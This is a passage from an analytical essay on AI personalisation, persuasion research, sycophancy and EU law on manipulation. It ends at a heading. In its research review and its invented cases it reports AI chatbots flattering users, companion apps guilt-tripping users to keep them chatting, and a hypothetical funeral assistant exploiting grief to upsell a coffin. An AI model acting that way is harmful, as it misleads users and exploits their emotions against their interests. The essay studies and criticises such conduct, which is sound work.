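The 81.2% combines the effect of the data with the effect of debating an AI instead of a person, though many readers took it as the effect of personalisation alone. The effect of personalisation is the difference between GPT-4 with the data and GPT-4 without it. The original article reported that this difference was statistically significant, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) attributed that result to a calculation error. The corrected estimate is that personal data raised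 the odds by 48.7%, with a plausible range from a 2.9% decrease to a 127.6% increase.

That range is wide because each version of GPT-4 debated only about 150 people. The range includes no effect, a small effect like the one in the larger study, and a very large effect. The two studies therefore hardly conflict, and the larger one's estimate is much more precise.

Differences in design may still matter. In the debates, GPT-4 had instructions to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it couldn't present many facts. Choosing the right argument for a particular person may be more valuable when there is room for only one. This guess would be easy to test.

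Earlier research on microtargeting (aiming political or commercial messages at narrow groups) also had mixed results. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found that ChatGPT messages matched to people's psychological profiles had more influence than generic ones. Hackenburg and Margetts had found no benefit from matching political messages to demographic traits, but in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) they agreed that their result did not rule out a benefit.

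### Tailoring can backfire

More recent experiments give little reason to think newer models have made tailoring much more powerful. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people in Britain about a fictional city's flood defences. Experts had recommended setting money aside for risks, and an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 argued that the experts were exaggerating. For some participants, it explained its arguments with analogies from their work, studies or hobbies.

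The plain assistant reduced people's confidence in the experts the most. Adding the personal analogies weakened this effect by about seven points out of 100, as did adding praise and emojis, but an assistant that did both was about as persuasive as the plain one. These differences did not carry over to decisions. With every assistant, between 54% and 60% of the people who had first approved the experts' budget then rejected it.

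The tailoring in this experiment was clumsy. The assistant said it would explain things "based on your background", which may have sounded like a sales technique. The tailoring also changed how the assistant presented its arguments but not which arguments it used. A system with evidence that a parent was worried about money could discuss price, which would be more useful and perhaps more persuasive.

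Bad data can also make a tailored message less effective than a generic one. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, a 2026 study of AI-written appeals for donations, found that personalised messages raised more money than generic ones in one experiment but not in another. In both experiments, messages tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones. Someone who once bought infant formula for a friend might likewise find advice for new parents less persuasive than general advice.

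Personalisation can look more effective in tests without human participants. In *Ψ-Bench* (2026), models were much more persuasive when they could see the listener's full profile, but another AI model scored the conversations. That model may give an argument a high score because it fits the profile, whether or not it would change a real person's mind.

### Five days with an assistant that remembers

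Most of these experiments involved a single conversation, whereas an assistant with memory can learn about someone over months. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, was closer to ordinary use. For five days, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships. One group's chatbot remembered the previous days' conversations, another's had a profile based on a long survey, and a third's had no personal information.

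By the fifth day, people in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot and considered it more competent and useful. Personalisation had no detectable effect on these changes. It also did not make people more likely to accept impossible suggestions in a test of how far they relied on the AI.

After the first session, people with personalised chatbots said they were less inclined to follow the advice. The chatbot with memory had nothing to remember yet, so its instructions to personalise answers may have put people off. The difference shrank over the following days.

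The number of personal details in people's messages did seem to grow faster when the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. With memory, people were also somewhat more willing to accept its plausible suggestions in the reliance test. Both findings come from exploratory analyses of a study that measured many outcomes, so they may not hold up. If the first one does, memory will help an assistant collect the information it needs for further tailoring.

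The study lasted only five days, and the researchers designed it to detect moderate differences rather than an effect as small as the one Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025. It is good evidence that memory does not quickly transform a chatbot's influence, but it provides little evidence about how memory affects someone who has confided in an assistant for two years.

### Influence through agreement

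An assistant can also influence people by confirming what they already believe. This is tailoring even if the assistant stores no profile of the user, because a model that agrees with everyone gives different answers to people with different beliefs.

The best-known case began on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users so much that social media filled with examples of it calling terrible ideas brilliant. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. According to One Useful Thing's *Personality and Persuasion*, the company said it had partly overreacted to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had not meant to manipulate anyone's feelings. OpenAI also said that memory had made the flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory generally did so.

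Later studies found such an effect in many models. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, tested 14 models with 3,298 messages written for fictional users. It counted agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim called for correction or doubt. Putting a matching profile just before the message raised the rate of sycophantic agreement by about seven percentage points.

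Some of this effect did not depend on information about the user being answered, since models also became more sycophantic after reading a conversation with a different fictional user. A long piece of impersonal analysis made them slightly less sycophantic, so personal conversation may itself push a model towards agreement. An AI grader scored the answers, but it matched human judgements about 92% of the time.

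Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real, everyday conversations between 38 American students and a chatbot. They then asked five models for advice on personal dilemmas, with and without a memory profile drawn from each student's conversations. With the profile, overly agreeable advice increased by 45% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for OpenAI's GPT 4.1 Mini.

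OpenAI's GPT 5.1 showed no significant change, so a profile does not have to make a model sycophantic. Jain argues in *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* (MIT LIDS) that developers can personalise a model in many ways without this side effect. For example, a model could mention the baby's age from a parent's profile and still tell her that waiting until morning is a bad plan.

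It is less clear that people teach models to flatter by rewarding flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three collections of human ratings and found that people preferred the more agreeable answer only slightly more often than the less agreeable one. The preference was often strongest when the user was right. Training on such ratings could still teach a model to agree too much if it learns that agreement gets higher ratings without learning when agreement is justified.

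### What flattery does to judgement

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments in which people sought advice about conflicts with others. Those who received sycophantic advice were less willing to take steps to repair the relationship. This may be partly because the sycophantic answers mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

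People nevertheless rated the sycophantic answers more highly, trusted the model more and were more likely to say they would use it again. A company that judged its assistant by user satisfaction could mistake the harm for an improvement. The effect also appeared in people who were not obviously vulnerable, whom laws on exploitation often don't protect.

These experiments compared flattering advice with more critical advice, but did not compare assistants with and without a user profile. Other studies show that profiles can increase sycophancy. It is reasonable to infer that a profile can harm a user's judgement by making the assistant more sycophantic, but a direct test would need to vary the profile and measure what users then decided.

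### Saying goodbye to a companion app

Companion apps offer chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners, and their makers have an interest in keeping users talking. De Freitas and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined 1,200 farewells on six popular apps. In roughly four out of ten, the chatbot responded with a tactic that could delay the user's departure. Some replies made the user feel guilty, some hinted at something interesting the user was about to miss, and others ignored the goodbye.

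The researchers then tested such replies in experiments with 3,300 American adults. The most effective replies increased people's activity after saying goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed mainly because they were curious or angry, not because they were enjoying themselves. The tactics also made people more likely to say they would stop using the app, so a company that used these tactics might lose customers in the long run.

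These replies respond to what the user has just said and can work without a detailed profile. A chatbot might apply guilt more effectively if it had information that its user was lonely, but short experimental chats cannot show what happens after months of attachment. According to Akbulut and colleagues, an earlier trial by Kirk and colleagues found that giving an AI access to past chats made people more likely to regard it as a friend than as a tool, but did not make it more engaging or affect users' social and emotional health.

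### Shopping assistants

The strongest evidence that AI assistants can change purchases comes from the e-book experiments by Salvi and colleagues. The share of people who chose a sponsored book more than doubled when the chatbot was told to persuade them. The five models did not differ significantly. People were more satisfied with the chatbots than with an ordinary search page, but no more confident that their book would suit them.

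The researchers varied the chatbot's instructions, not how much it knew about the shopper beforehand, so a stored profile cannot explain the increase. But shoppers tell a chatbot what they like as they talk, and it can use those details to present a sponsored book as a good match. The experiment cannot separate the effect of this tailoring from that of general salesmanship.

Researchers could measure the effect of a profile by having two assistants sell thermometers under the same instructions and telling only one of them which customers had newborns. They would also need to record what people spent, since choosing a free book is an easier decision than paying an extra $8. Salvi and colleagues cite estimates that 30% to 45% of American consumers already use generative AI to research and compare products, so the question matters commercially.

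### From opinions to lasting behaviour

Most of the opinion change in these experiments fades. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) contacted some participants again after a month, and 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. In the experiment that tested AI against debaters, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the professional fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

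A small lasting effect can still matter in a close election, and someone who talks to an assistant every day may have the same opinion reinforced many times. These studies do not show whether the effects of repeated conversations add up or people stop responding. Whether the effect lasts matters less for a purchase, because a parent who regrets it the next week has still spent the extra $8.

An AI system's effect on people's opinions is also a poor guide to its effect on their actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask people to sign real petitions, which required a name and an email address. In two experiments with 14,779 people, the conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. But the models and methods that changed opinions most did not produce the most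 signatures, and the two effects were almost uncorrelated. In the second experiment, supplying information about the issue was the best of eight strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures.

This limits what anyone can conclude from the finding that personalisation adds 0.43 points. It is well established that AI systems can persuade people without a profile of them, and that the forms of personalisation tested so far add little to their effect on political opinions. It is still unclear whether richer profiles would add more, or whether tailoring has a larger effect on what people buy or do.

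A profile may be more useful for choosing whom to approach than for choosing what to say. The petition conversations had most effect on the behaviour of people who already supported the cause, so a campaign that knew who these people were could get more signatures with the same generic message. Similarly, a shop that can identify new parents may only need to recommend the $28 thermometer to them and not to everyone else, without making a special argument for it.

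## What separates manipulation from permitted tailoring?

An assistant can influence a parent strongly by giving her good reasons, or slightly by playing on a fear, so the size of the influence does not show whether it was manipulative. Philosophers look instead at how the influence works and what the influencer was trying to do. They generally place manipulation between rational persuasion, which openly offers reasons or incentives, and coercion, which leaves a person no acceptable alternative, but they disagree about how to define manipulation.

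European law has its own tests, which overlap only partly with the philosophers', so some influence that many philosophers would call manipulative is lawful.

### Five cases

These invented cases show where the definitions differ:

- **The novice.** A parent asks how an infrared thermometer works. The assistant has a record that she never studied science, so it explains in everyday words and leaves out the physics.
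- **The health coach.** A smoker asks an app to help him quit and agrees that it may use his records to predict his cravings. When one is due, it warns him that he is about to lose a 12-day streak.
- **The political frame.** An assistant infers that a user is conservative and argues for wind power on the ground that it reduces dependence on imported gas. Progressive users hear about emissions instead. Both arguments are true.
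- **The grief upsell.** A woman tells a funeral company's assistant that her father died that morning. The assistant asks what he was like, waits until she is upset, and then calls a $6,000 coffin the last thing she can do for him. It doesn't mention the $2,000 one.
- **The flatterer.** A chatbot praises a user's weak business plan, and he keeps talking. Its developer trained it to prolong conversations, but nobody told it to flatter.

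### Does manipulation have to be hidden?

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. Strictly, the influence only has to be deliberately hidden to count as manipulation. Exploiting a weakness is the usual way to make hidden influence work, and targeting one person's particular weakness makes it more worrying.

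The reasoning is that people can correct for an influence they can see. A parent who sees that an assistant earns a commission can give its advice less weight. She doesn't need to understand the psychology behind every influence on her. Smokers, for example, know roughly why governments put frightening pictures on cigarette packets, so the pictures are not hidden influence. They would be a hidden influence if the alcohol industry had secretly paid for them to turn smokers into drinkers.

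Guilt trips are the standard counterexample to the hidden-influence account, which holds that manipulation must be hidden. *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2015) describes a father who wants his adult child to visit. He says that raising the child wasn't always fun and that he may not live much longer. The child can see what he is doing and may still feel manipulated. Defenders of the account reply that an open guilt trip is coercion if the child can't resist it, and otherwise just persuasion by bad reasons. That reply is hard to accept because it implies that a companion app that openly tries to make users feel guilty for saying goodbye is not manipulating them.

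Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, rejects the requirement but points out that it gave a clear way to tell manipulation from coercion, so anyone who drops it needs another way to tell them apart.

### Too little reflection

Sunstein, a legal scholar, calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage a person's capacity to reflect and deliberate. This makes manipulation a matter of degree. Subliminal advertising is a clear case, and a sign warning drivers about deer is clearly not one.

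True statements can fall between manipulation and permitted tailoring. Suppose a health campaign warns that people who don't follow its advice will triple their risk of dying from heart disease. If the risk rises from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000, the warning is accurate, but most people would worry much less if they saw those figures. Sunstein considers this mild manipulation, which might still be justified if it saved enough lives.

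Without the word "sufficiently", the definition would count a friend who recommends a film in a cheerful voice as a manipulator. But the word also leaves room for two people who accept the definition to disagree about almost any advertisement, because they expect different amounts of reflection.

Sunstein credits the philosopher Anne Barnhill with a counterexample in which someone uses vivid pictures to put a friend off a favourite dish. The friend might reasonably complain of manipulation, although some judgements, such as liking a food, are properly automatic and need no deliberation. Sunstein has since described manipulation more narrowly, as "trickery" that prevents people from deliberating (Sunstein, in *These Are the Silent Manipulations Most People Don’t Notice*). That description is easier to apply to the hidden commission than to the father's guilt trip, which involves no obvious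 trick.

### Faulty beliefs, desires and emotions

The philosopher Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers with ideal settings. Beliefs should be true, desires should be for things the person has reason to want, and emotions should suit the situation. Noggle defines manipulation as trying to move one of these levers away from its ideal setting.

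Noggle means the setting that the influencer believes is ideal. An adviser who frightens a parent because they wrongly believe her baby is in danger has made a mistake, but one who knows the baby is fine and frightens her to sell a thermometer is manipulating her.

People can also manipulate others into thinking better. Suppose a man accepts that he shouldn't drink tonight but plans to anyway. His friends know that he worries about his weight, so they post accurate articles about the calories in alcohol where he will see them. He reads them without suspecting a plan and stays sober. His beliefs are true and his desires have improved, but if he found out, he might well feel that his friends had manipulated him.

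### Not caring whether the reasons are good

For Klenk, manipulation is careless influence. The manipulator wants someone to do something and chooses a method without caring whether it shows the person good reasons to do it. This covers guilt trips, since a father who guilt-trips his child into visiting wants the visit and doesn't much mind whether the child has good reason to make it.

Klenk's account also suits AI systems unusually well. A developer who trains a shopping assistant to maximise sales may not want to mislead anyone, but training reinforces whatever wording sells, whether that is a useful comparison or a frightening anecdote. On Klenk's account, the developer's indifference to that difference is enough for manipulation.

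Klenk's account of manipulation may cover too much. Suppose a developer finds in testing that more people finish their tax returns when its assistant sounds cheerful, and adopts the tone for that reason alone. A cheerful tone gives nobody a reason to file, and the developer never considered whether it did. This seems to meet Klenk's test, but "manipulation" is a harsh word for it.

### When the pitch raises the price

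Ryan Calo's *Digital Market Manipulation* (2014) focuses more on what companies could do with such methods on a large scale. Earlier legal scholars had argued that companies would profit by exploiting biases that most consumers share. Calo added that a company with detailed data could look for each customer's own biases and the moments when that customer was easiest to influence, and could use the same data to set a personal price.

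The two uses strengthen each other. A parent who would normally pay no more than $22 for a thermometer might pay $30 at three in the morning, after reading about a fever that another family missed. The story raises her willingness to pay, and personalised pricing then lets the seller charge her the higher amount. The seller has partly created her willingness to pay, which economists usually treat as a fact about the buyer that the seller has to discover.

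Calo also described "disclosure ratcheting", in which a company prompts people to reveal more than they intended and uses what they reveal to design the next prompt. A chatbot that asks friendly follow-up questions could do this within a single conversation.

Because the theory concerns biases, it can miss simpler methods. An assistant that never mentions the $20 thermometer need not exploit any bias, and the parent may overpay even if she reasons perfectly well about the options she is shown.

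### Where the accounts agree

The table applies the four general definitions to the five cases. Calo's theory, which concerns sales, is most relevant to the grief upsell.

| Case | Hidden influence | Too little reflection | Faulty beliefs, desires or emotions | Indifference to reasons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novice | No | No | No | No |
| Health coach | No | Perhaps, but he consented | No, unless it exaggerates | Depends why the developer chose the prompt |
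| Political frame | Yes, if she can't tell it was chosen for her | Probably not | Only if the influencer thinks the reason is a bad one | Yes, if chosen only because it works |
| Grief upsell | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flatterer | Only if someone intended it | Only if someone intended it | Only if someone intended it | Yes |

Under all four definitions, the simple explanation is permitted tailoring and the grief upsell is manipulation. Both answers depend on personal data, so using a profile doesn't by itself make an answer manipulative. How the assistant uses the profile matters more. The novice would also have a complaint if the assistant simplified its explanation by leaving out the cheaper thermometer.

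Sunstein suggests that people who discover they have been manipulated often feel justifiably betrayed. This works well as a rough test. The smoker already knows how his coach works, but the grieving woman would probably be furious to learn why the assistant had asked about her father.

*Manipulation, Welfare, and Dignity* (Sunstein, 2016) recommends asking separately what manipulation is, what is wrong with it, and when it is justified. Doing so resolves some of the disagreement about the health coach. A warning about a lost streak may appeal more to the smoker's dislike of losing things than to his judgement. But he asked for this kind of help, and Sunstein thinks that consent can justify manipulation. His consent covers only what he agreed to, so agreeing to reminders would not excuse the app if it began selling him nicotine gum whenever it predicted a craving.

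The political case is harder because people tailor arguments to each other all the time. Someone who wants to persuade an uncle to support wind power will choose reasons that appeal to him, such as reducing the need for imported gas. But the uncle can guess why he is hearing that reason, and he can ask other relatives what they were told. A user may assume that the assistant has given her the best arguments it has, and she can't see what it tells anyone else. If the assistant told her that it had chosen the argument to suit her politics, that would answer the objection about hidden influence. It would not satisfy Klenk if the developer still cared only about whether the argument persuaded her.

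Three of the four definitions require a manipulator who means to influence someone in the wrong way. When an update made ChatGPT flatter users in April 2025, OpenAI said it had not meant to manipulate anyone's feelings. If that is true, the flattery could count as manipulation only under Klenk's definition, and only if OpenAI had been careless about why users liked the answers. If a developer discovers the flattery and keeps it because people stay longer, the influence becomes deliberate, and the other three definitions could also apply.

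### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned some uses of AI outright since 2 February 2025. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban on manipulation, in Article 5(1)(a), applies only if all of these conditions are met:

1. An AI system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
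2. The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. People take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability, or specific social or economic situation, if they materially distort behaviour and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The ban can apply even if the system uses no manipulative technique and does not impair the person's ability to make an informed decision.

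The European Commission explained both bans in guidelines published in February 2025, which do not bind the courts. The guidelines describe purposefully manipulative techniques as ones that are designed to undermine people's free choice or objectively aim to do so. A system can fit this description even if it learned the techniques by itself, for example because they earned high ratings from the people whose feedback trained it. On this reading, the flatterer's developer can't avoid the ban simply by saying that nobody ordered the flattery. The guidelines distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which may appeal to emotions as well as reason but is open about its aims and respects people's autonomy.

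The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and small harms can add up over time. Whether harm is significant depends partly on how severe it is, how many people it affects and whether it is reversible. In the guidelines' example of a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, the discomfort of quitting does not count as significant harm. The health coach is an easier case because it works openly.

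The Commission reads the ban on exploiting vulnerability more narrowly. Being unemployed or deep in debt, even temporarily, can count as a specific social or economic situation. Loneliness and "grievance", which seems to mean grief, do not count, because anybody can experience them. The woman whose father died would therefore have to rely on the ban on manipulative techniques, which the guidelines say may cover such cases.

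In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the AI Act to simplify it, but its proposal left both of these bans alone.

### Undue influence on consumers

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which dates from 2005, doesn't require significant harm. It bans aggressive practices, including what it calls undue influence. An authority has to establish three things:

1. The trader exploits a position of power over the consumer to apply pressure, in a way that significantly limits the consumer's ability to make an informed decision.
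2. This significantly impairs the average consumer's freedom of choice, or is likely to.
3. The average consumer therefore takes a transactional decision that he or she would not otherwise have taken, or is likely to. Transactional decisions include whether to buy something and on what terms.

Pressure is often the hardest to prove. In *Orange Polska* (2019), customers of a Polish phone company had to read and sign their contracts while a courier waited. The Court of Justice held that this was not aggressive in itself, but could become so if, for example, the courier warned customers that delaying would mean worse terms.

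Influence can be unfair even when it is open. The directive's list of practices that are always unfair includes telling a consumer outright that the trader's job or livelihood is at risk unless the consumer buys. This uses guilt openly, so on this point the directive is closer to Klenk's account than to the hidden-influence account.

Knowing a customer's weak points may itself give a trader power. Commission guidance from 2021 gives an example very similar to the grief upsell, in which a trader works out that a teenager is in a vulnerable mood and times emotional advertisements to match.

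In law, the average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. In *Compass Banca* (2024), a case about a lender that offered customers unrelated insurance along with their loans, the Court accepted that biases can impair this consumer's decisions. The ruling helps people who fell for a technique that would work on most of us, but it helps less if an assistant found a weakness that most people don't have.

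A separate rule protects consumers who are vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". If a practice is likely to affect only a clearly identifiable group of these consumers, and the trader could have foreseen this, authorities judge it by its effect on an average member of that group. Grief is not on the list, but when authorities decide whether a practice is aggressive, they must consider whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement. The funeral company knew about the death because the woman had just told its assistant.

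### What the Digital Fairness Act would add

The European Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would replace the directive, keeps the existing rules on misleading and aggressive practices. Article 10(1) would also forbid traders to design, organise or operate online interfaces in ways "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour.

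The wording comes from the Digital Services Act, which restricts manipulative interfaces only on online platforms and excludes practices that consumer or data-protection law already covers. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, Article 10 would apply to every trader with an online interface. A funeral company's own website would therefore fall under it.

The proposal also bans ten specific design tricks, such as fake notifications and repeated requests to reconsider a refusal (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026, in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*). The Commission could add to the list without new legislation. That would be useful if companies developed new tricks for chatbots, since a regulator doesn't have to prove how a listed trick affects consumers.

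It is unclear whether a chatbot's choice of words is part of how a trader "operates" an interface, or whether the interface is only the window in which the words appear. The first reading seems more sensible, because a chatbot's replies largely replace the menus and buttons of an ordinary website. It is also unclear what "manipulate" means, because the Digital Services Act does not define it. A court that required hidden influence would decide some cases differently from one that followed Klenk. The phrase "or otherwise" also suggests that manipulation must itself distort people's economic behaviour, which would exclude most political and personal conversations.

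The proposal would make it easier to bring such a case against a chatbot that keeps people talking. Under Article 3(3), continuing to use a service is a transactional decision, so a user would not have to buy anything (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026, in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*).

Article 17 deals separately with features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use, including automatic video playback, engagement streaks and certain interactions with AI. In most cases, companies would only have to let users turn these features off. The Commission considered turning them off by default for everyone but rejected the idea, partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, points out that 58% of the consultation respondents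 who wanted EU action preferred an opt-in. She also worries that companies will treat an off switch as a defence against charges of manipulation.

The same article could also apply to the health coach, since the smoker's 12-day streak looks much like the streaks other apps use to keep people playing. Giving him a way to turn the streak off would do him no harm, though having it off by default might inconvenience someone who had asked for it.

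### Who counts as vulnerable?

Article 5(3) of the proposal changes the test for vulnerable consumers by replacing "mental or physical infirmity" with "disability" and adding a reference to a serious misfortune or circumstance. The blog notes that this reference comes from the existing rule on aggressive practices.

The change would help the grieving woman. An authority could judge the sales pitch by its effect on an average recently bereaved person, rather than on an average customer who is thinking clearly. Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that people can be vulnerable because of their personal circumstances, as well as because they belong to a category such as the elderly.

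But a circumstance must be grave enough to impair judgement, and companies could exploit many that are not. Domínguez de Olazábal mentions exhaustion, loneliness and money worries. A tired parent may be easier to sell to at three in the morning even if a court would not consider her judgement impaired.

Some groups want to change the basic standard instead. BEUC, which represents consumer organisations across Europe, asks in its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) for a definition of the average consumer that reflects everyone's potential vulnerability online. A policy brief from the DSA Observatory (2026) proposes that exploiting "digital vulnerability" should breach a trader's professional duties, whoever the consumer is.

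CIPL (2026), a data policy think tank, takes the opposing view that the law already does enough, arguing that the EU has a mature set of rules based on recognised categories, such as children and sensitive data. Categories do give companies more certainty, because a shop can check whether a customer is a child more easily than whether she is lonely. But they fit AI assistants poorly, because an assistant can respond to a mood that lasts ten minutes. According to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*, the Commission's own review found that current consumer law is not clear or effective enough to address concerns about personalisation.

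### The five cases in law

These verdicts are predictions about how courts would apply the tests.

| Case | AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) and (b) | Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Proposed Article 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novice | Lawful | Lawful, if nothing important is missing | Lawful |
| Health coach | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| Political frame | Lawful, unless serious harm is likely | Not covered unless it promotes a product | Probably not covered |
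| Grief upsell | Unlawful if the loss is significant | Probably unlawful | Probably unlawful |
| Flatterer | Unlawful if serious harm is likely | Probably lawful | Possibly unlawful |

The grief upsell shows why the choice of law matters. The woman pays $4,000 more than she had to, which may be significant harm for a family with no savings but not for a rich one, so the AI Act might protect only some of the company's customers. Consumer law doesn't require significant harm, and it would be a stronger basis for a complaint even if the coffins differed in price by only $400.

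The flattered user has a weaker case under current consumer law because flattery is almost the opposite of pressure. Under the AI Act, his case depends on whether the flattery causes significant harm. An extra half-hour of chatting would not count, but putting his life savings into the business because of the praise may, though he would have to show that he would not have invested anyway.

### Manipulation that the law permits

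A great deal of commercial manipulation falls outside the AI Act's ban because it doesn't cause significant harm. Suppose an assistant knows that an anxious parent's baby is well but tells her about babies whose fevers went unnoticed, and she buys the $28 thermometer instead of the $20 one. This would probably meet all four definitions of manipulation, but losing $8 is not significant harm to her. A regulator could add up the losses of 10,000 parents, since the guidelines treat the number of people affected as relevant, but it is uncertain whether many trivial losses can add up to significant harm. Consumer law might still apply if the story misled her or put enough pressure on her.

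Requirements of intent and knowledge exclude other cases. The guidelines' broad reading of "purposefully" helps, but the consumer rule on misfortune applies only if the trader knows about the misfortune. If the funeral company's model had learned only which late-night customers accept the expensive option, the company might never find out that many of them were bereaved. Article 13, the proposed rule on personalised prices, has a similar gap. Most of the philosophers would also hesitate to call the funeral company's conduct manipulation, because nobody set out to exploit grief, but Klenk would not hesitate, because the company chose a method that works without caring why it works.

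Consumer law covers only commercial decisions, so it does not apply to the political frame, even if a campaign tells the assistant to hide how it chose the argument. The AI Act covers political behaviour but requires significant harm, and changing someone's mind about wind power does not obviously qualify. EU rules on political advertising restrict the use of personal data to target paid political messages online, but an assistant's ordinary answer is not an advertisement. The user would therefore probably have no remedy under any of these laws.

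Sunstein argues that manipulation is so common in advertising, politics and family life that a general ban would do more harm than good. He sees a stronger case for legal limits when the manipulator acts out of self-interest and succeeds in bypassing the person's judgement. The case of the frightened parent meets both conditions. American law has no general ban on manipulating consumers, so the FTC would have to show that the sales pitch was deceptive or unfair.

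Personal advice is the least regulated of all. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he should apologise to a friend. The chatbot tells him he did nothing wrong, because its developer has found that people who hear this come back more often. He doesn't apologise, and the friendship ends. The aim was hidden and the advice gave him a false belief about his conduct. But he bought nothing, and a court may not regard a lost friendship as significant harm. His best argument under the Digital Fairness Act would be that the flattery kept him using the service, which has little to do with losing his friend.

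## Where does the comparison with pricing fail?

Tailored answers differ from personalised prices in seven ways that could weaken the comparison, although pricing shares some of these problems. A parent who overpays for a thermometer has a receipt showing what they paid, but the man who never apologised to his friend paid nothing for the chatbot's advice and may still think it was good.

### Prices can be subtracted

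A parent who pays $28 when others pay $20 has lost $8. Suppose she also asks an assistant about her baby's temperature. The answer she gets is shorter and calmer than the one a stranger gets, adds a warning about young babies, and leaves out a sentence about cheap thermometers. Some of these changes help her and one may cost her money, but there is no common unit for adding them up.

It is also unclear what to compare her answer with. The baseline could be the answer a stranger would get, the answer she would get with memory switched off, or what a careful doctor would tell her. A model may answer the same question differently each time, so even a single baseline can be a range of answers.

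Prices are easier to compare than AI answers, but the difference is smaller than it seems. Whether most of ZipRecruiter's customers gained from personalised prices depends on the baseline, since they gained relative to $327 but lost relative to $99. Courts also compare treatment that has no price, such as the height of electricity meters in *CHEZ*.

An investigator can examine one feature of the answers at a time, such as how often an assistant mentions a cheaper thermometer, instead of adding all the features together. Researchers can sometimes put a rough price on a recommendation. Salvi and colleagues offered people cash instead of the e-book they had chosen. In a pilot, almost everyone preferred $2 to the book, but about 35% of people turned down $1. Pricing medical advice this way would be much harder.

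### The same answer for everyone

Charging everyone the same price is a reasonable default, even if some buyers would do better without it, but giving everyone the same answer often is not. An assistant that explained infrared sensors in the same words to a physicist and a ten-year-old would fail at least one of them. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) cites research in which records of a user's past activity improved personalised output across a range of tasks. Shoppers can still buy at ordinary prices if personalised pricing is banned, but banning personalised answers would remove much of the reason for using an assistant.

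Insurance is a better precedent than groceries on this point. Nobody expects all customers to pay the same premium, so the legal question is whether the insurer has an acceptable reason for charging them differently. In the EU, insurers may charge more for a powerful engine but may not set premiums by the driver's sex. Similarly, an AI system has good reason to adjust medical advice to a baby's age, but a mother's anxiety is a bad reason to hide the cheaper thermometer from her.

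An assistant can also tailor some parts of an answer and keep the rest the same. It could use simpler words for some people and still show everyone the same products and the same notice about commissions.

The insurance comparison is limited because an insurer can check its claims records to see whether powerful engines lead to expensive accidents, but an AI company may have no comparable record of whether a simpler explanation helped the reader.

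### When influence changes what people want

A parent who overpays for a thermometer can judge the loss by the standards she had before, because she still wants a working thermometer and her $8. But someone who has taken an assistant's advice may judge that advice by standards the assistant helped to form. For example, if a chatbot convinces a man that he was right to quarrel with his brother, he may see no harm in having been convinced.

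In the e-book experiments, most people who had kept their book still kept it after Salvi and colleagues revealed which books they had promoted. It is hard to tell whether these people liked the book or the persuasion had worked, and a court would have the same difficulty with a satisfied customer.

Pricing also has this problem to some extent, because a frightening sales pitch can raise what a parent is willing to pay. Researchers can also measure influence without asking people whether they feel harmed, by comparing them with a group that had no contact with the assistant. But this only measures the change in their views, and doesn't show whether the change was harmful, because good arguments also change people's minds.

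A regulator would have to decide which of a user's preferences count, because an assistant can change them. Going by what people wanted beforehand would fault an assistant that persuaded a contented smoker to quit, while going by what they want afterwards would permit any manipulation that worked. The most attractive standard is what they would want if they knew how the assistant had influenced them, but people can know this and still be influenced. Pricing law can mostly avoid the question because almost everyone would rather pay less for the same thing.

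### Months of conversation

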